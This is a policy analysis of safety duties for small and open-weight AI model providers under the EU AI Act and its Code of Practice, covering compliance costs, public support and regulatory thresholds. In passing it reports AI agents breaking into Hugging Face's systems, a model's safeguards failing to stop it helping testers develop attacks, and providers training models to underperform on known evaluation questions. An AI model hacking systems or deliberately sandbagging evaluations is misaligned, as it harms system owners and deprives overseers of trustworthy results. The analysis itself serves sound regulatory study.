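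Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. A closed model with equal abilities gives criminals a poor substitute for an open one if its provider bans them. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes this point about organised cybercrime, which Saxe thinks a private, semi-autonomous assistant could transform even if it is weaker than the best closed model. On this view, the marginal risk of GLM-5.2 was large even though stronger models already existed, because nobody could monitor how people used it.

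If each provider compares its model with the latest open one, small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each of ten releases raises a criminal's chance of success by one percentage point. Every provider can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the releases raise the chance by ten points. The Code of Practice limits this problem by requiring a "similarly safe or safer" model to score no higher than its reference model, apart from negligible differences.

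The marginal-risk argument is most useful for deciding which models need a full evaluation. It cannot justify an exemption for small companies, because the risk a model adds doesn't depend on who made it. The argument also requires someone to measure that risk, and a provider exempt from testing could not show that its model adds little to existing dangers, even if that were true.

### The defenders' head start

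Closed models have reached each level of hacking ability first, so the companies that make them are usually the first to discover a new danger. Defenders can use the months before an open model catches up to find and fix flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If defenders fix the flaws in time, an open model with the same ability does less harm when it arrives, and exempting its provider is less risky.

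The head start helps, but it is short. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals run software with a serious flaw, and that a tenth of those still at risk install the fix each month. If the open model appears after five months, 590 hospitals, more than half, will still be vulnerable. A duty that postponed the release by two months would reduce that number to 478, protecting another 112 hospitals. Z.ai's two-week delay would protect about 30.

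Fixing software flaws can also create new openings for attackers, as the Firefox test showed, because they can use a published fix to find the flaw. A head start is worth less against dangers that have no quick fix. A software company can send out an update in days, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly.

Defenders benefit from open models too, so a duty that delays the models harms safety as well as costing money. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in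 a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's skilled engineers could use the model immediately, but a hospital would probably have to wait for a security company to build a product on it.

The argument also assumes that small providers stay behind. That has been true of open models so far, but an exemption based on size would still apply to a small company that reached a dangerous capability first. Defenders would then have no head start, and no large company would have tested for the danger beforehand.

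### Providers outside the law's reach

All the open models in the 2026 tests above came from China. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the threat to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. If these companies ignore European or American rules, dangerous models will be available anyway, and the duties will burden only the small companies that obey while bringing Europe few benefits.

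This objection is strongest against rules for models that add little to what Chinese developers already publish, and weaker against rules for models that would be ahead of theirs. It also applies to duties on large companies, so anyone who accepts it in full should want to exempt Google as well as start-ups.

Regulators can reach some foreign companies too. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 and sells its services abroad, so a fine or a sales ban could hurt it. An AI Office order restricting a model would deter Airbnb or a bank from using it, but would have no effect on a criminal who already had a copy.

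The United States has relied on cooperation. According to EconoTimes, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary evaluation process through which developers might give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and The Next Web reports that the framework does not yet seem to cover open models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights after they were published, so the results could serve as a warning but could not affect the release.

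Anonymous providers are harder to regulate. The technology companies that opposed early limits on open weights in July 2026 conceded that later versions of a published model can be hard to identify. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the result under a false name has no staff or turnover that regulators could measure, and no reason to comply. Training the original model is much harder to hide, because whoever sells or rents out 2,000 advanced chips usually knows the customer. But if efficiency doubles every eight months, 250 chips could do the same work two years later.

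## Helping small providers meet the same rules

A legislature that gives small providers the same duties as large ones can lower the cost of meeting them in several ways. One is to provide templates, which save time on paperwork but don't help a company that needs a biologist to test its model.

| Form of help | Who pays | What it makes cheaper | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and an advice desk | The EU | Documentation, and finding out which duties apply | Yes |
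| Regulatory sandboxes | National governments, or the EU for its own | Compliance for AI systems, not for models | One national sandbox was running in May 2026, and the rest are due by August 2027 |
| Free evaluation software | The British government | The provider's own tests | Yes |
| Publicly funded outside evaluation | The EU, if the AI Office agrees | Outside testing under the Code | Only at the AI Office's discretion |
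| Public computing | The EU and its member states, or California | Training a model and running tests on it | Yes in the EU, planned in California |
| Shared testing | The providers | Test methods and specialist staff | Occasionally, between large developers |

### Advice and templates

The AI Act Service Desk is a team of specialists who work with the AI Office and answer questions that companies send through an online form. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, the desk's website also has a searchable copy of the Act and a Compliance Checker, which companies can use to find out whether they have duties under the Act and how to meet them. The website opened in English, French and German, with the other EU languages due in early 2026. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* still described the tool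 as a beta version in spring 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published how many small companies use the desk or how long they wait for answers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 62*, the Act also requires the AI Office to provide standard templates, and member states to offer training, set up channels for questions and help small companies take part in writing technical standards. Small companies pay lower fees when an outside body certifies a high-risk system.

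Advice is most valuable to a company that may have no duties at all. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model might learn from one email exchange that its changes fall far below the one-third compute threshold. Templates help most with small general-purpose models, for which documentation is relatively expensive. A good template that halved a €20,000 documentation bill would save the company €10,000. The same saving would matter little to a company whose model has systemic risk, because most of its costs are for testing.

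### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under the EU's rules, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the company then develops and tests its system for a limited time, sometimes with real users. The authority advises on how to comply and writes a final report that other regulators must take into account in the company's favour.

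A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the Act during the tests. It must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. Under the European Commission's draft rules, SMEs would take part for free unless the sandbox incurred exceptional costs.

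Few companies have been able to use a regulatory sandbox. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and Spain's authority drew on the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published that December. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that there was still only one sandbox in May 2026, when the EU agreed to move the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027.

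The European Commission expected the AI Office's EU-level sandbox, which would give small companies priority, to start in 2028. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed non-binding common principles for national sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

Supporters of regulatory sandboxes mostly rely on evidence from British finance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that companies which completed testing in the UK financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment, and that the sandbox sped up authorisation by 40%. The first figure probably overstates the effect, since companies that pass a regulator's tests are likely to be better than average. The Regulatory Review cites a study in which participants still raised significantly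 more than similar companies outside the sandbox. But higher investment isn't evidence that the products were safer, and critics quoted in the same article think a sandbox can make a product look officially approved without addressing wider risks. They also doubt that small companies have the legal expertise to apply and take part.

A model provider gains little even from a good sandbox, because the sandbox rules cover AI systems, not models. A start-up could test a chatbot there, but it would still have to evaluate the chatbot's underlying model under Article 55.

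### Free software and public computing

The British government's AISI published Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. Anyone can use it for free. Inspect gives a model a series of tasks, lets the model use tools inside a sealed-off computer, scores the results and keeps a log that other people can check. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, another evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect.

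These are skilled evaluators, and a start-up testing its first large model would need more than the software. It would also need somewhere safe to run code the model writes, computers powerful enough to host the model, and a way to track what the tests cost. AISI found that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely write down how they did it. In 2026 it published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own methods with links to the code it can share. The playbook can save engineers a lot of time, but someone still has to decide which dangers to test for and what the results mean.

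The EU also offers computing power through its AI factories, which are supercomputing centres where start-ups can apply for free computing time and technical help. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists them among the policies that accompany the law. The EU had chosen 19 of them by October 2025, and it and participating countries planned to invest €10 billion in supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027. The factories are meant to help companies develop AI, but a company could also use their chips to test a model.

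California has done less. SB 53, the law that gives small frontier developers lighter duties, also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A consortium must send the legislature a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027, but the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the state budget funds them.

### Who could pay for outside evaluation

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a small provider can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation but has no right to receive it. The AI Office pays outside evaluators, but they work for the regulator. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help in monitoring compliance. Five of the tender's six lots each cover a type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and the other concerns AI agents.

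The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that over three years the group will work out how attacks with these weapons could happen, develop tests and assess advanced models. It does not mention testing models for small companies.

If these contractors published their tests and the scores they considered dangerous, small providers could run the tests themselves. That might be worth more to them than a grant, because they would know in advance what the AI Office was looking for. But a company could train its model to do well on published questions, so the contractors would have to keep some questions secret.

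The EU spends far more on building AI than on this kind of testing. Its GenAI4EU programme, which funds companies and researchers to develop and use generative AI, has committed nearly €700 million, about 77 times the value of the tender. If an outside evaluation for a small company cost €500,000, the tender would cover only 18 evaluations.

Providers can also share the cost. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. This shows competitors can cooperate on testing, but both companies had large safety teams. The Code also lets providers jointly forecast when their models will reach higher levels of risk, which would spare a small company some research.

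### One company's bill

The start-up from the competitiveness argument has 40 employees, spends €10 million renting chips and pays €8 million a year in salaries. Suppose it has trained a model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to publish the weights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every provider of such a model to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

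The Code's guideline is at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it does not set a team size. In this example, two engineers and one specialist evaluate each risk in-house, and two outside evaluators then examine it for another 20 days. The company's own staff cost €1,000 a day and specialists cost €3,000, close to the rate The Future Society used. The other quantities are rough assumptions.

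| Work before release | Without help | With free software and a shorter report | If the state also pays for outside evaluators and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the test software and secure computers | €120,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Evaluating four risks inside the company | €400,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Outside evaluation, with one engineer to assist for 20 days | €500,000 | €500,000 | €20,000 |
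| Retraining a copy of the model as an attacker would | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Computing for all the tests, 50,000 chip-hours | €90,000 | €90,000 | none |
| Analysing the risks and writing the report | €80,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Protecting the weights until release | €120,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| **Total** | **€1,350,000** | **€1,250,000** | **€680,000** |

On these figures, the help a small company can count on today saves it about 7%. If the state paid for outside evaluators and computing, the saving would rise to half. Most of the remaining cost is the time of staff who understand the model, and the state can't easily supply such people.

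Ten small companies could reduce the cost of specialists by hiring them together. If each needs a biologist for 20 days, one biologist could work for all ten in a year. At a salary of €250,000, each company would pay €25,000 instead of €60,000. Sharing specialists for all four risks would cut the cost in the last column to €540,000. But the Code's drafters expected it to cover so few companies that there may not be ten small ones among them. Each company would also be letting someone who works for its competitors examine its unreleased model.

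The four internal evaluations take 16 weeks if the company does them one after another. During that time it pays about €2.5 million in salaries, possibly without any income from the model. Doing them at the same time takes four weeks but occupies eight of the company's engineers, a fifth of its staff. The outside evaluation could add four weeks. A public call for evaluators can also take four weeks, but the company can issue it during training.

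Under the Code, a company is expected to run lighter tests throughout training and need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid. A company that starts early could therefore finish much of the work by the end of the training run. It would still have to test the final version, because the last stages of training can change what a model can do. A public loan could cover salaries while the company waits.

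### When users run the model themselves

Some duties cost less for a provider that publishes its weights. The security requirements end on publication, and the provider can give outside evaluators access to the released version by letting them download it. If a version with fewer safeguards exists, the provider also has to give evaluators access to that version.

The Code suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs that people are misusing the model. Measures that make the model itself less dangerous have to be taken before release.

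A provider can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it. That was more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could withstand. Filtering increased the computing needed for the original training by less than 1%.

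The filtered models could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than any model with systemic risk, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering looks less promising for preventing hacking, since much of the same knowledge is useful for writing and protecting software. GLM-5.3 became better at attacking software by practising in a controlled environment, so removing text would not necessarily have prevented that improvement.

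A small company also has to decide what to filter before it knows what the model can do. It can't fully correct for filtering too little without retraining the model, which costs €10 million in this example, and filtering too much may make the model less useful to doctors and biologists. The Code acknowledges that targeted methods take more technical effort than blunt ones.

**Testing the model in its worst foreseeable form.** Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, the provider needs to know how dangerous it could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and another on hacking competitions. Both were weaker than o3, a closed model OpenAI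 had already released. The biological version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a test of how often the original model refuses requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it tested for only two dangers, with the methods available in 2025. The weights stay the same after release while the tools around them improve, so a model that passed in 2025 could do more harm in 2027.

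Few start-ups could repeat the experiment at the same standard. Under the Code, a provider's testers only have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. A company worried about a small criminal gang doesn't need OpenAI's resources to meet that requirement, but it would have to do considerably more if it expected a foreign government to retrain the model.

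A provider can release a model in stages, offering it through its own website first and publishing the weights later. In between, the provider can watch how people misuse the model, and outsiders can test it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability in the meantime.

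Counting both dates, that left at most eight working days, short of the Code's 20. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping the testers develop attacks. Moonshot still published the weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A staged release gives people time to find a problem, but it protects people only if the provider is willing to change its plans. Under the Code, a provider can release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, so a bad result in the first stage should stop the second.

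A small company that already planned to sell access through its own website could use this approach at little extra cost. For a research group with no servers to run the model for the public, the first stage might cost more than the tests.

### Arguments against public help

**There may not be enough evaluators.** SecureBio, which tests models for biological threats, won a contract from CAISI in the United States before the EU's, which is its second major government contract (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI leads one lot of the EU's tender and is a subcontractor on another. This suggests that governments are drawing on a small group of specialists, although two organisations are too few to show how large the group is. If it is small, grants will at first mostly raise the price of evaluations, leaving small companies without a grant worse off.

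Over time, steady public demand should persuade more people to become evaluators. Governments could speed this up by training evaluators instead of giving companies money to compete for the existing ones. Shared software also lets each evaluator test more models. But if the shortage lasts, small companies will probably need the Code's exception for companies that search for evaluators without success more often than Google does.

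**The same officials may have to both help companies and police them.** A small company that asks the AI Office for support is telling its regulator that it can't meet its duties alone, so it might prefer not to ask. This conflict has become sharper since July 2026, when one amendment both provided for an EU-level sandbox and expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. Officials who have spent months advising a company may also be reluctant to conclude that its model is unsafe, because that would reflect badly on their advice.

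Sandboxes deal with the first problem by protecting companies from fines if they follow official guidance. The Code offers no equivalent protection to a provider that asks for help with outside evaluation. The EU could have this help come from a separate body that cannot issue fines and shares what it learns with the AI Office only if it finds a serious danger. Britain's AISI is not a regulator, which may make it easier for companies to cooperate with it, but it also cannot order anyone to delay a release.

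**Taxpayers might be subsidising dangerous products.** If the state pays part of the compliance costs, more companies may decide to build models that are risky enough to need an evaluation. The effect on the start-up in the example would probably be small. The most generous package in the table is worth €670,000, about 3.5% of what the company spends on building and testing its model, and the company has already paid for the training.

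Free computing power deserves more scrutiny, because a company can use the same chips to make a model more capable. The state could limit the subsidy to tests and pay the evaluators directly. It could also decide who gets help by how much money a company has, instead of by its turnover and number of employees. A company whose model became profitable could repay the grant. Companies that received help would still have to hold back any model that failed the tests.

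**Funding does not settle which tests are good.** Hugging Face made this argument in its December 2024 response to the first draft of the Code. It thought the draft's list of systemic risks gave too much weight to remote dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to "loss of control", which it considered speculative and poorly defined. It was more worried about failures when companies use unreliable AI in critical services, such as a fault in AI-written code causing a worldwide computer outage.

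Hugging Face thought this choice favoured large developers. When scientists agree on how to measure a danger, small companies can use the same open tools as everyone else, but otherwise each company has to invent its own tests and defend them to the regulator. A large company can assign more people to that work, even if the work makes nobody safer. Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to lead the work on risks, with a body such as the AI Office's scientific panel coordinating them and developers supplying information.

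The final Code met the objection only partly. The first draft listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, and the final version makes four of them compulsory, including loss of control and weapons. Hugging Face already thought that cyberattacks were better grounded than most of the other categories, and the evidence on hacking has since become much stronger, as government testers can now measure how far a model gets through a simulated attack. A start-up can copy that kind of test, but it has much less to copy when it has to show that its model won't escape human control or manipulate large numbers of people.

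The AI Office's contractors could fill some of that gap, since part of their work is to agree on threats, tests and thresholds outside the large companies. Until they do, the AI Office could accept simpler evidence from all providers on the risks scientists understand least. That would reduce the advantage of having a large compliance department without exempting small companies from the tests that work.

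## Hard cases for each threshold

A law that treats some providers more lightly than others needs a test to sort them. The test can be based on a provider's staff and turnover, its revenue, the compute used to train its model, the model's capabilities, or its number of users. The choice hardly matters for most companies, since a start-up with a weak model and few customers is below any sensible threshold, but less ordinary providers can be above one threshold and below another.

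Suppose a law imposed full safety duties on every provider above one of these thresholds: the EU's limits for an SME, $500 million in revenue, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, performance close to the best models at a dangerous task such as hacking, or 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five invented providers and one real model illustrate which providers each threshold would cover.

- **A funded laboratory** has 100 staff, no revenue and $3 billion from venture capital funds. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only for its own research.
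- **A distiller** has 12 staff. It spent less than $1 million on computing to train a small model on the outputs of a strong one, and the small model is almost as good at hacking.
- **A university consortium** has published a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model is well behind the best ones. The university that coordinates the project has 8,000 staff and an income of €900 million.
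- **A giant's laboratory** has 60 staff and belongs entirely to a company of 100,000. It publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model hacks about as well as the best closed ones.
- **A modifier** has 200 staff and a turnover of €30 million. It took an open model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used another 2 × 10²⁴ to make it much better at attacking software.
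- **ESM3** is a family of models that design proteins. Anyone can download the smallest one.

| Provider or model | Is the model dangerous? | Staff and turnover | Revenue | Training compute | Measured capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded laboratory | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Distiller | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
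| University consortium | No | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Giant's laboratory | Yes | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unknown, because nobody can count the copies |
| Modifier | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| ESM3, smallest version | Disputed | Depends on its owner | Depends on its owner | Not covered | Covered only if the test includes biology | Not covered |

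The measured capability threshold gives the best results here, but partly because the examples assume somebody has tested each model accurately. The other thresholds need much less information.

### Staff, turnover and revenue

The funded laboratory counts as an SME because it has few staff and no turnover, and venture capital funds that do not control it do not add to its headcount. In California, its lack of revenue would put it in the class with lighter duties, so it would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from using its model internally, although it uses the model only internally.

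The laboratory's position in the EU is uncertain even though its model is 20 times over the compute threshold. The European Commission's test is whether internal use is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights, and a laboratory with no products might meet neither condition. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the EU AI Act. The question became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that enforcement was unclear in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

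The consortium has the opposite problem. Its training run cost about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour, but the coordinating university is far too large to be an SME. Five universities could probably avoid this by founding a company and taking 20% each. An owner's staff count toward the company's size only if the owner holds at least 25%, and the company itself might have ten employees.

A large company could use the same gap. If it cut its stake in the laboratory to 24% and kept its influence through a computing contract, the laboratory could become an SME. A minority stake might also work in California if the large company did not control the laboratory. A company's class in California depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company with growing revenue can also gain by releasing a model in December instead of January. In December 2027 its class depends on its 2026 revenue,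 but from January 2028 it depends on its higher 2027 revenue.

### The one-third rule

The Commission uses a third of the original training compute as its indicative threshold for when a company has changed someone else's model significantly enough to become a provider. For the model in the example, that is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $22 million of computing. The modifier used a tenth of the threshold, so it has no model duties.

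The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a third of the compute means a third as many tokens if the number of parameters stays the same. A fixed amount would have treated two companies differently for adding the same data to models of different sizes.

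That is fair to modifiers, but it is a poor guide to risk. A start-up that adds just over 10²³ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP becomes a provider after spending about $112,000, while a company that spends $20 million making a much stronger model better at hacking does not become one. The start-up would have only lower-level duties covering its own changes, but it would still have more duties than the company with the dangerous model.

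The rule makes more sense if the original provider has already dealt with smaller changes. The Commission justifies it by arguing that the provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including further training on hacking. But if the provider has published the weights, it can do nothing about a modification that turns out worse than expected.

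Another gap lies just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold. Under the indicative test, neither company has the heavier duties, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Three unrelated companies could also each add 30% to the same model in turn with the same result, because the guidelines have no rule for adding modifications together. The Commission could still decide that one of these changes was significant, since the one-third figure is not binding.

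The test can be stricter for a modifier that does not know how much compute was used to train the original model. A modifier that adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model in the example is not a provider if it knows that figure. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, its limit falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and it becomes a provider. When a company adapts a model through the developer's own interface, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier, because the developer controls the weights.

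### ESM3

ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, shape and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, so a scientist can try thousands of designs before making any in a laboratory. This is useful for developing vaccines, and possibly for making a pathogen harder to treat or detect.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They relied on their reading of the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cited researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk, so it remains uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is.

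ESM3's legal position is clearer. The Act can class only general-purpose models as having systemic risk, and ESM3 fails the Commission's indicative test for these because it neither generates language nor turns text into images or video. The guidelines also list a model built only for physical systems as an example that falls outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act itself is more ambiguous. One of its recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion.

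The paper puts the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. This looks like a mistake, because the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, is below the compute threshold as well as outside the language test.

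The error affects the paper's proposal to drop or loosen the language requirement in the guidelines, one of its four remedies. That change might cover the largest version of ESM3, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters, but probably not the smallest, which has no filters. The Commission could instead interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 directly. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk, or they could use other laws, such as export controls. An amendment would fit the problem best, but it would take years.

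### Designation below the compute threshold

The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to judge whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy used in training), and the kinds of input and output. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission has to weigh these criteria together. None of them concerns the provider's size, so the Commission could designate the 12-person distiller's model. It is less clear whether it could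 do so if the model were excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. For the giant's laboratory, the duties would begin too late to affect copies people had already downloaded. If a provider passed 10²⁵ FLOP and failed to notify the Commission, its duties date from the moment it met the condition, and it can be fined.

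Reports that the Commission designated models in May 2026 are unconfirmed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from the start of enforcement, mentions no designation and says the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document that gave lower priority to rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can designate models under the existing criteria without new rules, but the evidence suggests it probably has not done so yet.

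### Is 10²⁵ FLOP out of date?

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold dates from 2023, when The Future Society knew of only two models above it, one of them unconfirmed. Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had reached the threshold. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The current number is therefore probably well above 33, though many developers keep their training compute secret. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would give a better figure.

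According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

The case for raising the threshold rests partly on staffing. Uuk notes that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so 40 covered models would leave it with about one official per model. A higher threshold would also spare small companies whose models are no longer close to the best. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once saw automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage of compute thresholds, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But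 the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run now cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

But a higher threshold would miss more dangerous models. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude GPT-5, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ is right. The present threshold already misses efficient models that outperform older ones above it. Raising it would cover fewer models unnecessarily but miss more of these efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on the compute used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, become less effective as developers turn to other ways of improving models.

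The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Its research centre, the JRC (2025), had a pool of experts write six reports on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds. Meanwhile, a small company with an outdated model just above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it has to comply while it waits for an answer.

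Compute is also harder to count when a model learns from another model's output. The distiller's model has 30 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so training took 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one. If the stronger model uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating the 2 trillion tokens took another 4 × 10²³. The Commission counts that compute if the data are not publicly accessible, but excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. The total is then 7.6 × 10²³, about a thirteenth of the threshold. Even if the distiller had discarded nine of every ten samples, which also count, the total would be only 4.4 × 10²⁴.

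A provider close to the threshold could reduce its counted compute by publishing its synthetic data, since the compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count. It could also benefit from the permitted error of 30%, which makes an honest estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP acceptable even if the true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### Capability and reach

A capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to identify, but someone has to evaluate the model before anyone knows whether the duties apply. If every small provider had to pay for a full evaluation to prove it was exempt, the exemption would save it little. A short, cheap screening test could rule out most weak models. The Commission says it is looking for measures that are relatively easy to use, especially for smaller companies, and may consider benchmarks in future.

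Providers can also game a capability test by training a model to do badly on known questions or by not looking for a dangerous ability. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, adds that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as "frontier", what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to define frontier models by relevant capabilities and update the definition as those capabilities change. Providers would then have less discretion, but a small company would find it harder to know a year ahead whether it would be covered.

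Reach is easier to establish for a service than for a downloadable model. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had until the end of November to comply. Uuk describes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, of the research organisation interface, who thinks the DSA is suited to addressing risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and children. She considers the AI Act necessary as well because the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models.

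A user count suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as manipulation. It is a poor test for hacking or biological weapons, where one user can do great damage. The distiller could have a few hundred customers, one of them a criminal gang. Regulators can also apply a user count only after release, and a company near the limit might split its service into several apps, each with fewer than 45 million users, unless the regulator counted them together.

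### Regulating companies instead of models

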